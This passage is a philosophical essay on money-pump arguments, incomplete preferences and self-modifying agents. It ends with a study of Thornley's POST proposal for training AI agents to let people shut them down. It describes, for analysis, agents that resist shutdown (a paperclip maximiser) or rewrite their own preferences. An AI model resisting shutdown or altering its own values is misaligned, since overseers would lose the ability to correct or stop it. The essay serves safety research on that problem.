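Without the third offer, the agent would accept B once it had become C, so accepting C at the start means ending up as B. It prefers A to B, so it refuses C and remains A. The agent never reaches an offer of A− in either case, yet it becomes C if the series ends with that offer and remains A if it doesn't.

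Longer series follow the same pattern. If the offers repeat in the order C, B, A−, the agent ends up as C when the number of offers is odd and stays as A when it is even. An agent that expects a hundred offers therefore refuses the first one, but accepts it if it learns that there will be a hundred and one.

A self-modifying agent may never face a last offer, because each successor can modify itself again. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* points out that backward induction has no obvious starting point in an infinite series.

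The length of the series matters less if the successors judge differently from the original agent. If C keeps only criterion 3, which ranks C first, C will refuse every later offer. The original agent can predict this and prefers C to A, so it accepts C however long the series is.

Backward induction also needs a best option at every step. The majority agent has one here because each offer is a choice between two results, and it always prefers one of any two. *Acyclicity of Preferences, Nash Equilibria, and Subgame Perfect Equilibria* (2007) shows that when preferences are totally ordered, the method produces a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each choice is best given the choices that follow. The method may fail for arbitrary preferences. If the series ended with a choice among A, B and C, the majority agent would prefer another option to whichever one it predicted, so backward induction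 would fail at that last choice, which is where it starts.

### Choosing a plan

A resolute agent facing the three offers has four plans. It can refuse C and stay as A, stop at C, stop at B, or accept all three offers and end as A−. Each plan is certain to lead to one successor, so the agent ranks the plans as it ranks the successors, in a circle. The uncovered set removes the plan that ends with A− and leaves the other three. The agent could stick to any of these, but being able to commit gives it no basis for choosing among them.

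*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes resolute choice as enforcing the strategy the agent judges optimal at the first step, which always gives the agent an undominated strategy. The majority agent judges no strategy optimal, so it has no strategy to enforce. The paper also raises the question of why an agent's successive selves should cooperate. If the agent modifies itself, these selves may be different programs. If the plan is to become C and stop, C has to refuse to become B, even though it prefers B to itself.

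Commitment protects the agent from A− if it has adopted one of the other plans, but choosing a plan without committing to it doesn't. In naive choice, the agent considers the plans still open at each step and starts on an acceptable one, without asking whether it will keep to it. Gustafsson shows that a naive agent using the uncovered set can still end up as A−. It sets out to become B and accepts the first two offers. By the third offer, it can no longer become A, so nothing covers A−, and the agent chooses A− over B.

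### Can foresight stop a money pump?

Gustafsson retells the first published money pump, from 1955, in which a dean charges a new professor $20 for each of three contract swaps, and the third swap restores the original contract. In 1986, the philosopher Frederic Schick replied that someone who foresees the whole series of swaps can refuse to trade. The majority agent does something similar when it stops at C.

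This defence works only if a refusal ends the series. In 2000, Wlodek Rabinowicz published a pump in which it doesn't. The agent gets exactly three offers, and any offer it refuses is repeated in the next round. Depending on its current state, it can change from A to C, from C to B, or from B to A−.

At the third offer, the majority agent accepts whatever change it is offered, because it prefers each offered form to its current one. At the second offer, if it is C, accepting will lead to A− and refusing will lead to B, so it accepts. If it is still A, accepting will lead to B and refusing will lead to C, so it also accepts. At the first offer, accepting leads to A− and refusing leads to B. The agent prefers A− to B, so it accepts all three offers and becomes A−. A refused software update usually remains available, so this version may be closer to real self-modification than one in which a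 single refusal ends the offers.

Backward induction here requires the agent to trust its future choices even after it has made a mistake. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, points out that an agent that refuses the first offer has departed from what backward induction recommends, and so has some reason to doubt that it will choose well later. Suppose it expects that accepting the first offer would lead to further mistakes and leave it as C, whereas refusing would lead to B. It prefers B to C, so it refuses. The mistakes it expects would all follow an irrational acceptance, so they are consistent with the assumption that it chooses well as long as it has made no mistake.

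*A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) presents another series of offers in which backward induction leads a cyclic agent to defeat itself, without requiring that kind of trust. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz later designed a simpler series, the upfront money pump. The majority agent starts as A and receives offers of A−, B and C, in that order. Accepting any offer ends the series.

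| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: C | C | A | accept |
| Second: B | B | C, through the third offer | accept |
| First: A− | A− | B, through the second offer | accept |

The agent immediately becomes A−, although it could have stayed as A by refusing three times.

The argument assumes only that the agent chooses rationally, and expects to keep doing so, as long as it has made no irrational choice. Suppose it could reach the third offer without choosing irrationally. It would accept C there, so refusing B at the second offer would mean giving up B for C, which is irrational. It therefore can't reach the third offer without an irrational choice. Now suppose it could reach the second offer without choosing irrationally. It would have to accept B there, so refusing A− at the first offer would mean giving up A− for B, which is also irrational.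 The only rational choice at the first offer is therefore to accept A−.

Some philosophers object that A isn't available at the first offer, because the agent can't make its later self refuse B and C. If so, A− is the best result it can secure. Gustafsson agrees that the first choice is rational given the agent's preferences, but argues that the preferences are at fault, since their cyclic structure prevents the agent from getting A. This seems right, and it also means that a verdict can be definite, and correct by backward induction, even though every criterion counts against it.

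Arif Ahmed proposed a rule called self-regulation, under which an agent avoids, if it can, any option that might lead to a result it would reject from the full menu. An agent that chooses from the uncovered set rejects A− from the full menu, so under this rule it would refuse the first offer. Gustafsson replies that the argument for accepting the offer still applies, and he constructs a money pump in which the rule does not protect the agent.

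That pump starts with the die roll that gives A, B and C a one-third chance each. Suppose each successor has two worse copies, ranked directly below it by every criterion: A− and A−− for A, and likewise for B and C. Before the roll, someone offers the agent an equal chance of A−, B− and C− instead, with no further offers. If it refuses, then after the roll it will be offered C−− in place of A, A−− in place of B, or B−− in place of C. It would accept any of these trades because it prefers what it is offered, so refusing the first offer leads to an equal chance of A−−, B−− and C−−. Accepting the first offer is better, so the agent settles for a worse copy of each successor to prevent itself from reopening the choice. Self-regulation can't forbid this, because neither available result would be acceptable from the full menu.

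Dougherty's own money pump doesn't use backward induction. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. For a small fee each time, a seller will offer to swap her vanilla for strawberry, then her strawberry for chocolate, then her chocolate for vanilla. Whether or not she makes the other two trades, each trade gives her something she prefers to what she gives up. She therefore makes all three and ends up with the same ice cream and less money. Foresight doesn't help, because refusing any one trade would leave her with a combination she likes less.

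Dougherty assumes that Jones ranks the flavours the same way however much ice cream she has, and that her decision about one trade doesn't cause her decisions about the others. He also accepts that the argument doesn't apply to circular preferences over indivisible options. An agent choosing a single successor has such preferences, so this money pump can't exploit it, but it could exploit an agent that ran A, B and C on separate machines and chose a replacement for each.

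### What is wrong with losing?

Money-pump arguments assume that it is irrational for an agent to end up as A− when it could have stayed A. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, asks why this is irrational. If the agent's preferences between outcomes are the only standard, ending up as A− conflicts with its preference for A over A−, but ending up as A conflicts with its preference for C over A. Every possible result conflicts with some preference, and Thoma argues that the preferences alone give no reason to treat the first conflict as worse.

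The conclusion is too strong if the uncovered set, which Thoma later proposed, is a legitimate rule, since it uses only preferences and excludes A−. But her explanation of the fault, which appeals to the desires behind an agent's preferences, is convincing. Someone who is pumped gives up something they want, such as money, and gets nothing in return. Similarly, the majority agent does worse by every criterion if it becomes A− rather than A.

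If rationality is based on desires, being pumped is also weaker evidence that an agent's preferences are irrational. An agent could protect its desires by acting against a preference at the crucial moment, or by changing a preference temporarily, and still keep its cyclic preferences most of the time. Thoma concludes that an agent has an instrumental reason to make its preferences acyclic only if it wants its choice dispositions to be stable over time and across different choices. The majority agent's criteria, as they stand, don't include that desire.

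### The case against keeping to a plan

A resolute agent can escape the upfront pump by planning to refuse every offer. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how this might work and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments.

On the simplest account, the agent follows its plan even when it prefers not to, so at the third offer it refuses C and stays as A. Gustafsson objects that an agent's preferences should already reflect everything it cares about, so acting against them is irrational. David Gauthier defended resoluteness by comparing the result of the plan with what the agent would have got without it. Here the plan gives A, while an agent without a plan would have taken A−. Following Michael Bratman, Gustafsson answers that by the third offer this comparison no longer applies, because the alternative to A is now C.

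That answer is strong if preferences are the final standard. Thoma's view gives the resolute agent a better reply, because a preference can misrepresent the desires behind it. But this reply doesn't show that the majority agent should refuse C. Two of the agent's three criteria favour C over A, so its preference for C over A seems to represent them accurately enough.

In two other accounts, the agent changes itself when it adopts the plan. It either revises its preferences so that it wants to follow the plan, or makes itself unable to deviate, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast. Gustafsson argues that if an agent has to revise its preferences to escape, the original preferences still look irrational. Both accounts also add an option that wasn't in the original series, which the agent wouldn't take if it cost enough.

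An agent that can rewrite itself may have these options. It could become a locked version of A that cannot install updates. But this locked version is another successor that the agent has to compare with the others. If locked versions of B and C are also available, and the criteria rank all three locked versions as they rank the originals, the locked versions form a cycle too.

On two more accounts, the agent values keeping to its plans for its own sake. It might have a second-order preference for doing so, or it might treat "A, having kept to the plan" and "A, having abandoned it" as different outcomes. Gustafsson argues that the second-order preference belongs among the agent's overall preferences, so the first account turns into the second. He also argues that having adopted a plan is no reason to follow it, and that a lost chance to become A is a sunk cost. As he acknowledges, this restricts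 what an agent may rationally care about, which purely formal decision theory doesn't do. Someone who thinks that rationality doesn't restrict an agent's ends can therefore reject this part of his argument.

On the last, more modest account, the agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. This policy may protect an agent with gaps in its preferences, but it doesn't protect the majority agent, which has a preference at every step.

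### Backward induction and gaps

Suppose the unanimity agent is A. It is offered a change to B and, if it accepts, will then be offered a change to A−. Backward induction starts with the choice between B and A−, but the agent doesn't rank them, so it has no basis for predicting which it would choose. Accepting the first offer could lead to B, which the agent doesn't rank against A, or to A−, which is worse than A.

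Gustafsson argues that the agent must refuse to trade A for B. A sequence of choices that ends with A− is irrational, because the agent could have kept A. The second choice isn't irrational, since by then A is gone and the agent doesn't prefer B to A−. So the first choice must be irrational. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does afterwards, so accepting B is irrational even if the agent then keeps it.

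The refusal is harmless in this series, but the same caution costs the agent something in a longer one, which Gustafsson calls the precaution money pump. The agent starts as A and receives offers of A−, A−−, B and B−. Again, accepting any offer ends the series. Backward induction with precaution then goes as follows:

- At the fourth offer, the agent doesn't rank A against B−, so it might choose either.
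- At the third offer, refusing B might lead to B−, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to B. It accepts B.
- At the second offer, the agent doesn't rank A−− against B, so it might choose either.
- At the first offer, refusing A− might lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to A−. It accepts A−.

The unanimity agent ends up worse off by all its criteria, although it could have kept A by refusing every offer. Gustafsson treats this as evidence that gaps in preferences are themselves irrational.

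In 1995, Rabinowicz offered another way to handle gaps, the splitting procedure. Wherever the agent might choose more than one option, it divides the whole problem into separate versions, each assuming one choice at that point. It then solves every version and picks its favourite solution.

In the short series, one version assumes that the agent will stop at B, so it can stay as A or become B, since it doesn't rank them. The other assumes that it will go on to A−, so it should stay as A. Together, the two versions permit A or B but never A−. But an agent that sets out for B has to stop there, even though it doesn't prefer B to A−. It follows its plan unless it has a positive reason to deviate, as in the most modest account of resolute choice.

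### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen extends this approach in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). The paper addresses a dispute over Elliott Thornley's proposal to use preferential gaps to build AI agents that let people shut them down. John Wentworth and David Lorell had argued that agents with gaps would choose strategies that are worse, by their own preferences, than others available to them. Petersen aims to show that a suitable choice rule prevents this.

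The rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, has two conditions:

- The plan must be acceptable now. Its result must survive Bradley's strong maximality, which excludes losing options and their exact equals.
- The plan must not have been strictly worse, earlier on, than another plan that was open to the agent at the time.

The unanimity agent's preferences are transitive, so the first condition only requires that it prefer none of its current options to the plan's result. Suppose this agent starts as A and faces the original series of C, B and A−. At the start, it may plan to end as A, B or C, but not as A−, which is worse than A. If it accepts C and then B, its last choice is between B and A−. The first condition allows both, but the second excludes A− because the agent could have stayed as A. The agent therefore ends as A, B or C, the same three successors it was permitted to choose in a single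 choice from the full menu.

Petersen distinguishes preferences that force an agent into a sure loss from preferences that only permit one. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. His first six propositions concern agents whose preferences are Suzumura consistent, which means they have no cycle that includes a strict preference.

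| Proposition | Way of choosing | Are the results certain? | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopic, with strong maximality | yes | No series can force it into a sure loss |
| 2 | Naive, with the new rule | yes | It ends only with strongly maximal results |
| 3 | Naive, with the new rule | no, but the chance of an event can't depend on what the agent plans to do after it | Its later judgements of plans agree with its earlier ones |
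| 4 | Sophisticated, with splitting and ordinary strong maximality | yes | It may end up with something worse than it could have had |
| 5 | Sophisticated, with splitting and the new rule | yes | It ends with a strongly maximal result |
| 6 | Sophisticated, with splitting and the new rule | no, and without the restriction in Proposition 3 | Its later judgements of plans agree with its earlier ones |

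The first result follows almost directly from the definition. A series can force a myopic agent to change only by offering it things it strictly prefers. If the agent ended up with something worse than it started with, those preferences would form a cycle, which Suzumura consistency forbids. In the precaution money pump, a myopic unanimity agent would refuse A− because it prefers its present form, while the cautious agent accepts A− only because it looks ahead.

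The second result is that a naive agent's judgements agree over time. If it finds a plan acceptable now, it will still find it acceptable later, because its options only become fewer and a plan that survived comparison with a long list also survives comparison with a shorter one. The agent must also never accept a plan later that it would have rejected earlier, and the second condition of the rule ensures this. Without that condition, the unanimity agent could reach B and then find A− acceptable, as it did when it accepted every offer that wasn't worse than its current form.

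Ordinary strong maximality fails in Proposition 4 because backward induction compares only the options that survive later choices. Suppose an agent prefers D to E and E to F but doesn't rank D against F. These preferences aren't transitive, but they contain no cycle. The agent can take F now or choose between D and E later. It predicts that it would choose D, so it may take F, even though it could have had E, which it prefers to F. Dynamic Strong Maximality excludes F because it compares F with every plan that was open at the start, including the one that leads to E. Transitive preferences would also prevent this choice, because the agent would then prefer D to F.

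The restriction in Proposition 3 rules out cases in which someone predicts the agent's later choice and acts on the prediction beforehand. Petersen's example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent's plans affect the probability that it faces a given choice. A sophisticated agent can handle such cases because it considers only plans it would carry out. The result for a resolute agent needs no separate proof, since such an agent carries out whichever plan it judged acceptable at the start.

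These results all assume that the agent's preferences stay the same, that the series is finite, and that the agent knows the structure of the series, although it may be uncertain how chance events within the series will turn out. The propositions don't apply to the majority agent, because its cycle violates Suzumura consistency. Foresight combined with a suitable rule can therefore protect an agent with gaps from a sure loss in a known series, but it gives no comparable protection to an agent with a cycle.

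Petersen and Gustafsson disagree about the final choice in the precaution money pump. An agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality can refuse A− at the start, because it knows that if it later refuses B, it won't then accept B−. Gustafsson would ask why it shouldn't accept B−, since by the fourth offer B is gone and the agent doesn't prefer A to B−. Taking B− may make its earlier refusal of B look foolish, but on his view that doesn't make taking B− irrational.

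He may be right that rationality doesn't require the agent to refuse B−, but Petersen's rule doesn't need it to. The rule never tells the agent to act against a preference, so the agent can follow it at the fourth offer without doing anything irrational. Gustafsson's remaining argument is that accepting a risk of A− is irrational even for an agent that is certain it will choose something else. This is hard to believe of a program that can inspect its own rule and predict that it will stop at B. If the prediction is reliable, the program won't end up with A−, so it doesn't need to refuse B to avoid it.

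Like the memory-based rule for committees, Petersen's rule works only if each successor inherits a record. For Petersen's rule, the record must show which forms were available earlier. Without it, a successor that had become B could accept A− and violate none of its preferences.

The record can also settle a choice that the preferences leave open. For example, the unanimity agent might first improve either A− to A or B− to B, and then choose its successor. If it improves A−, it then chooses between A and B−, which it doesn't rank. Dynamic Strong Maximality excludes B− because the agent could have improved it to B, so the agent must become A. If it improves B− instead, it must become B rather than A−, although it doesn't rank those two either.

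## Does an agent with gaps have reason to fill them?

An agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid a sure loss by planning ahead, but it might do even better by rewriting itself to fill the gaps. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that such an agent always has an incentive to do this. They credit the idea to Nate Soares, who persuaded Wentworth to drop his earlier view that incomplete preferences needn't leave an agent worse off.

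### A contract about pizza

In their example, John and David have to share one pizza.

| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Sometimes someone offers them a different pizza, and they swap only if both prefer it. Together they behave like a unanimity agent with two criteria. They prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of those two.

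John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but their vetoes stop them from getting there by way of anchovy. So they sign a contract in which John gives up his veto over the first swap and David gives up his over the second. Their joint preferences now rank sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese, with no gaps.

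Suppose they start with mushroom or anchovy, each with probability 1/2, and then get a single offer, which is equally likely to be mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni.

| | With both vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of mushroom | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Chance of anchovy | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance of pepperoni | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| David's expected utility | 13/6 | 14/6 |
| John's expected utility | 10/6 | 11/6 |

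The contract allows two extra swaps, each with a 1/6 chance of coming up. One brings in anchovy as often as the other removes it, so the net effect is to move 1/6 of the probability from mushroom to pepperoni. Each of them gains 1/6.

The three-criteria example has the same structure, with A− for mushroom, B for anchovy and A for pepperoni. Under the matching contract, the unanimity agent would accept a change from A− to B and a change from B to A. Criteria 1 and 3 would no longer block the first change, and criterion 2 would no longer block the second. With the same odds, the contract would move 1/6 of the probability from A− to A, which is better on all three criteria.

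### Why the contract may need a lottery

The numbers balance in this case because both vetoes come up equally often. If the pair starts with anchovy three times in four, David has to give way three times as often as John, and the contract lowers David's expected utility by 1/12.

Wentworth and Lorell fix this by drawing lots when the contract is signed. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability 1/3. The chance of anchovy then stays at 3/4, another 1/12 of the probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni, and both gain 1/12. A suitable probability always exists. The chance of anchovy rises continuously as John becomes more likely to give up his veto and falls continuously as David does, so one of them can give up his veto for certain and they can adjust the other's probability until the two effects cancel.

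The general argument concerns agents with strongly incomplete preferences, meaning that the agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. According to the argument, such an agent can always fill its gaps, at random if necessary, so that some probability moves from a less preferred option to a more preferred one and nothing else changes. If no three options have this pattern and the preferences contain no cycle, a utility function already fits them, because it can give equal numbers to options the agent doesn't rank. The conclusion is that only utility maximisers have no incentive to change their preferences.

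Whether a gap counts as strong depends on which options are on the list. If the draw lets David keep his veto, the pair still has a gap between anchovy and pepperoni, but no other topping distinguishes that gap from a tie. If a slightly better anchovy pizza were added and the pair still couldn't rank it against pepperoni, the gap would become strong and they would need another contract.

Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch and list several problems with it. Moving probability from one option to another may affect later swaps. If offers name the pizza to give up as well as the one to receive, it can make sense to take a worse pizza to trade later. For example, vegetarians might be willing to give up sausage for mushroom. The contract would then have to use each pizza's trade value, which changes with time and new information. John and David might also disagree about which offers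 are likely and so fail to find terms that suit both. This last problem matters less for a single agent, whose criteria can share the same beliefs.

They also admit that John and David's foresight is inconsistent. The two consider future offers when they sign the contract but ignore them when they decide whether to swap.

### Are the gaps to blame?

Elliott Thornley replied that the veto rule causes the loss, not the gaps. He proposed another rule, which he called Caprice. Under Caprice, the agent must not make a series of trades if another available series would give a result at least as good on every one of its utility functions and better on at least one. It may choose freely among the remaining series.

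Suppose the pair has mushroom and knows that it will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni. Under Caprice it accepts the anchovy, because keeping the mushroom would leave it with something worse than the pepperoni it could have had. It may then keep the anchovy or take the pepperoni. It never ends up with mushroom, so it would gain nothing from a contract. When an agent knows in advance what it will be offered, Caprice works much like Dynamic Strong Maximality.

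Thornley argues that an agent that foresees the offers can avoid the loss and keep its gaps, while one that doesn't foresee them has no reason to change because it doesn't know it is losing anything. The contract argument is therefore strongest when a far-sighted designer sets the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Wentworth and Lorell mention evolution and machine-learning training as possible designers. A self-modifying agent could also be such a designer if it built a successor that only compared options by a fixed ranking, perhaps because planning takes a lot of computation. But an agent that has the resources to build a successor that plans doesn't need to fill the gaps.

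Filling gaps doesn't always help a short-sighted successor either. To adapt one of Thornley's examples, suppose the unanimity agent expects to choose between A− and B−, which it doesn't rank. Half the time, taking B− would let it swap to A afterwards, and half the time, taking A− would let it swap to B. It can't tell which case it is in. If it takes A− with probability *p*, it misses an available improvement with probability *p*/2 + (1 − *p*)/2, which is 1/2 whatever *p* is. A new preference between A− and B− changes only *p*, so it would help only if one case were more likely than the other.

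Wentworth answered that looking ahead isn't enough, because an agent may not know which offers will come. When he and David consider swapping mushroom for anchovy, they don't know whether anyone will later offer them pepperoni. Thornley extended his rule to cover this uncertainty. The agent predicts what it would do after each possible offer, treats each present choice as a lottery over the results, and rejects any lottery if it prefers another available one.

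In the single-offer case, the extended rule lets the pair compare whole policies before it knows its starting pizza. The contract's policy has a higher expected utility for both people than the veto policy, so Caprice rules out the veto policy. But once the pair has mushroom and the only offer turns out to be anchovy, Caprice allows it to accept or refuse. So the pair gets the full benefit of the contract only if it carries out the policy it adopted earlier. Doing so never requires it to act against a preference, which makes this commitment much easier than the kind a cyclic agent would need.

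Wentworth also noticed that the agent in Thornley's examples is indifferent to filling its gaps and never prefers to keep them. He suspected that small examples make this indifference look more common than it is, because they implicitly give most trades no chance of happening. If an agent will never have to choose between two options, a preference between them would make no difference, so it has no reason to fill that gap. In a world with many possible offers, fewer gaps would be of this kind.

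Thornley accepted that the indifference was a problem for his own plans. The goal-preservation argument gives an agent a reason to keep its preferences but not its gaps. If the unanimity agent came to prefer A to B, it would choose A over B in future, and its present self has no objection to that. He considered two remedies. One was to train the agent to value its existing pattern of preferences for its own sake. The other was Tim L. Williamson's argument that filling gaps often leads to choices that look bad from the agent's present point of view, though the short version of the argument had not convinced Thornley.

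So an agent that plans well has no reason to fill the gaps in its preferences, but so far it also has no reason to refuse to fill them. A slight advantage in speed or memory could therefore be enough to make a successor without gaps preferable.

### Do gaps survive repeated choice?

An agent might also keep its gaps but gradually come to behave as though it had none, which Petersen calls trammelling in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. For example, suppose the unanimity agent believes that its only options are A and B, and becomes B. It is then unexpectedly offered A−. If it follows a rule that guards against sure losses, it has to refuse, since it knew it could have been A. It has to do this even though it doesn't rank B against A−. After enough such choices, it might look just like an agent with a complete ranking.

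Petersen argues that trammelling doesn't occur if the agent knows in advance which offers are possible. He relies on Richard Bradley's distinction between permitted, required and actual choices. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up. But it was equally free to walk towards the water, so its walk doesn't show that it prefers hay.

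For unexpected offers he proves three results, all of which leave out chance events:

- Proposition 7 says that if the unexpected offers bring no new final results, the agent's choice among the results it originally found acceptable stays arbitrary.
- Proposition 8 allows new results and assumes transitive preferences. The agent follows a stricter rule, under which it never picks something if it knew it could have had something better earlier. Its choice stays arbitrary among options that it doesn't rank against one another, provided it prefers no other result to any of them.
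- Proposition 9 also assumes that comparability is transitive. This means that the options fall into separate classes, and the agent compares options within a class but never across classes. There are then at least as many options between which its choice stays arbitrary as there are classes.

The idea behind Proposition 9 is that the agent may have to choose the best option in a class, but never has to choose one class over another. Petersen uses a corollary to conclude that the number of classes permanently limits how far trammelling can go. The unanimity agent has three classes: A with A−, B alone, and C alone. It remains free to choose among A, B and C however many surprises it meets.

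The assumption about classes is hard to satisfy, though. If the list also includes a successor that crashes at once, all three criteria will rank it last. The agent can then compare that successor with both A and B but still can't compare A with B, so its options no longer form separate classes. The pizza example also violates the assumption, because John and David can compare cheese and sausage with everything. Proposition 8 still protects the choice among A, B and C, so the unanimity agent doesn't lose much. But the count of classes won't apply to most agents that choose among real programs.

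In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that this only moves the trammelling to the beginning. The agent picks one of the permissible plans and from then on acts as if it had a complete ranking that fits that plan. He thinks it doesn't help that nobody knew beforehand which ranking it would be, and that what matters for controlling an AI system is what it does after it has picked a plan. Another participant added that foresight can force a choice between unranked options. For example, an agent that starts as A− and can become B, and then A, must leave A− for B to avoid a sure loss.

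Petersen replied that no complete ranking predicts what the agent would do in new situations. Offered A, A− and B, the unanimity agent may pick either A or B. Suppose an observer concludes that A and B are tied. Since A is better than A−, the observer must expect the agent to choose B when offered only A− and B, but it might choose A−. If the observer instead concludes that the agent prefers B to A, the observer will be wrong about the first menu whenever the agent picks A.

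The dispute is about whether preferences consist in the choices an agent would find permissible or in the choices it actually makes. If we start a thousand copies of the agent from scratch, some become A, some B and some C, which is good evidence of a gap. If we instead copy the agent a thousand times just after it has settled on a plan to become B, all the copies carry out the plan, and a complete ranking with B at the top predicts everything they do.

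Petersen seems to be right about whether the agent has reason to fill its gaps. An agent that has settled on B hasn't acquired a preference for B over A. If someone then offers it an improved version of A that it had never considered, it may accept or refuse, whereas a successor that preferred B by a wide margin would have to refuse. Wentworth's question is still more important for anyone who has to deal with the agent after it has made its plan.

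### Gaps about shutdown

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training capable AI agents not to resist shutdown by giving them Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown, and its length is the number of time steps before shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories with the same length, but none between trajectories with different lengths. Thornley defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

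These agents fit Petersen's assumption about classes much better than the unanimity agent does, because each length can form its own class. They also have a reason to leave gaps alone, because they satisfy the principle that an agent with no preference among several options won't pay to make some of them more likely. In Thornley's example, a wheel decides which flavour of free ice cream a customer gets, and the seller offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. A customer with no preference among the flavours would refuse.

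Rewriting oneself also takes resources. An agent that follows this principle will refuse to spend them if filling a gap only makes A more likely and B less likely. The principle covers only changes that leave every option possible. The agent's refusal partly answers Thornley's earlier worry about indifference, but it doesn't answer the contract argument, because the contract also replaces some of the chance of A− with a chance of A.

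An agent with a multi-utility representation needn't follow Thornley's principle. Take the earlier successors X and Y, which score 10 and 0 on the first utility function and 0 and 10 on the second, so that an equal chance of each scores 5 on both. Suppose the agent can raise the chance of X to 90% by giving up one point on each function. The scores become 8 and 0, which is better on the first function and worse on the second. The agent therefore has a gap between making the trade and declining it, whereas the principle would require it to prefer declining. Thornley argues that violating the principle looks incompetent, and that training would remove the habit of giving something up for changes the user doesn't care about. That is a reasonable prediction about trained systems, but the principle is an extra requirement that doesn't follow from having gaps.

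Thornley derives a property called Neutrality from POST, this principle, and some further conditions. Suppose two options give positive probability to the same lengths. A neutral agent chooses the first if it is at least as good given each length and better given at least one, even if the two options give those lengths different probabilities. His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips.

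| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip, probability 0.9 | 3 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 2 paperclips, probability 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists. A neutral agent compares 1 with 0 and 3 with 2, and allows shutdown.

The obvious objection is that this reasoning resembles a well-known mistake. Someone who refuses to pay $10 to protect their car might reason that they would rather have the money whether or not the windshield gets smashed, overlooking that paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely. Thornley answers that the car owner prefers an intact windshield to a smashed one, whereas the POST-agent has no preference between a shorter and a longer trajectory.

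Neutrality gives the agent a stronger reason to keep its gaps. Suppose it could fill them by ranking all trajectories by their total number of paperclips, whatever their length. The agent predicts that its successor would resist shutdown in the example. Since the agent prefers allowing shutdown, the change is bad by its own preferences. Williamson's argument requires a reason of this kind.

The conflict also arises outside the paperclip example. Suppose a short trajectory and a long one can each turn out bad, middling or good. A neutral agent prefers "middling if short, good if long" to "bad if short, good if long", whatever each option's chances of being short or long. An expected-utility maximiser could agree only if it gave a middling short trajectory at least as much utility as a good long one, since the first option could be almost certain to be short and the second almost certain to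 be long. By the same reasoning, a middling long trajectory would need at least as much utility as a good short one. But a good long trajectory is better than a middling long one, so a middling short trajectory would have to be better than a good short one, which contradicts the ranking of short trajectories. So no expected-utility function can fill the gaps and keep all the neutral agent's preferences.

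With a few more assumptions, Thornley shows that the agent ranks options with the same possible lengths by adding up their expected utilities given each length. Its remaining gaps are between options that differ in which lengths are possible. He argues that a competent agent never faces such a choice, because it never gives any length a probability of exactly zero. If it did, and updated on its evidence in the usual way, nothing it learned could raise that probability. So the gaps the agent could fill without contradicting itself are all between options it will never have to choose between.

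The contract argument still has some force here. In the single-offer pizza case, suppose mushroom and pepperoni stand for short trajectories and anchovy for a long one. The contract raises the chance that a short trajectory is pepperoni from one in three to two in three and leaves the long trajectory unchanged, so a neutral agent prefers the contract's policy. The agent can follow that policy without filling any gap, but it has to switch between short and long trajectories depending on how things are going. Wentworth raised a similar worry about Thornley's proposal, that the agent might sometimes try to cause shutdown and sometimes try to prevent it.

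Thornley's proof that a neutral agent allows shutdown assumes that every way of resisting has an alternative that allows shutdown and is at least as good given each length and better given at least one. He thinks this nearly always holds, because the agent could put the resources it would spend on resisting directly towards its goals. In the pizza case, the assumption fails if switching takes few enough resources, because no policy without switching does as well. The case is artificial, but it suggests that an agent that chooses whole policies in advance, as the reply to the contract argument recommends, may be harder to keep neutral than one that judges each choice as it comes.

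Thornley also considers agents that build other agents, and points out that a program can easily make a perfect copy of itself, which would be neutral too. To make a capable agent that wasn't neutral, it would probably have to train one, and would then have the same difficulty as human developers in getting the new agent to do what its maker wants. This practical obstacle applies to systems that consist of a huge number of learned parameters, but not to the idealised agent that can install any successor it likes.

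### Which ranking would the agent adopt?

Even if the contract argument succeeds, it doesn't determine which complete ranking the agent should adopt. Wentworth and Lorell describe that choice as a bargaining problem.

The single-offer pizza case already has many solutions. If John gives up his veto for certain and David gives up his with probability 1/2, David gains 1/4 and John gains nothing. Swapping their roles swaps their gains. A range of contracts between these extremes leaves both better off than keeping the vetoes would, including the original contract, which gives each a gain of 1/6. Among the contracts in which at least one person gives up his veto for certain, none is better for both than any other.

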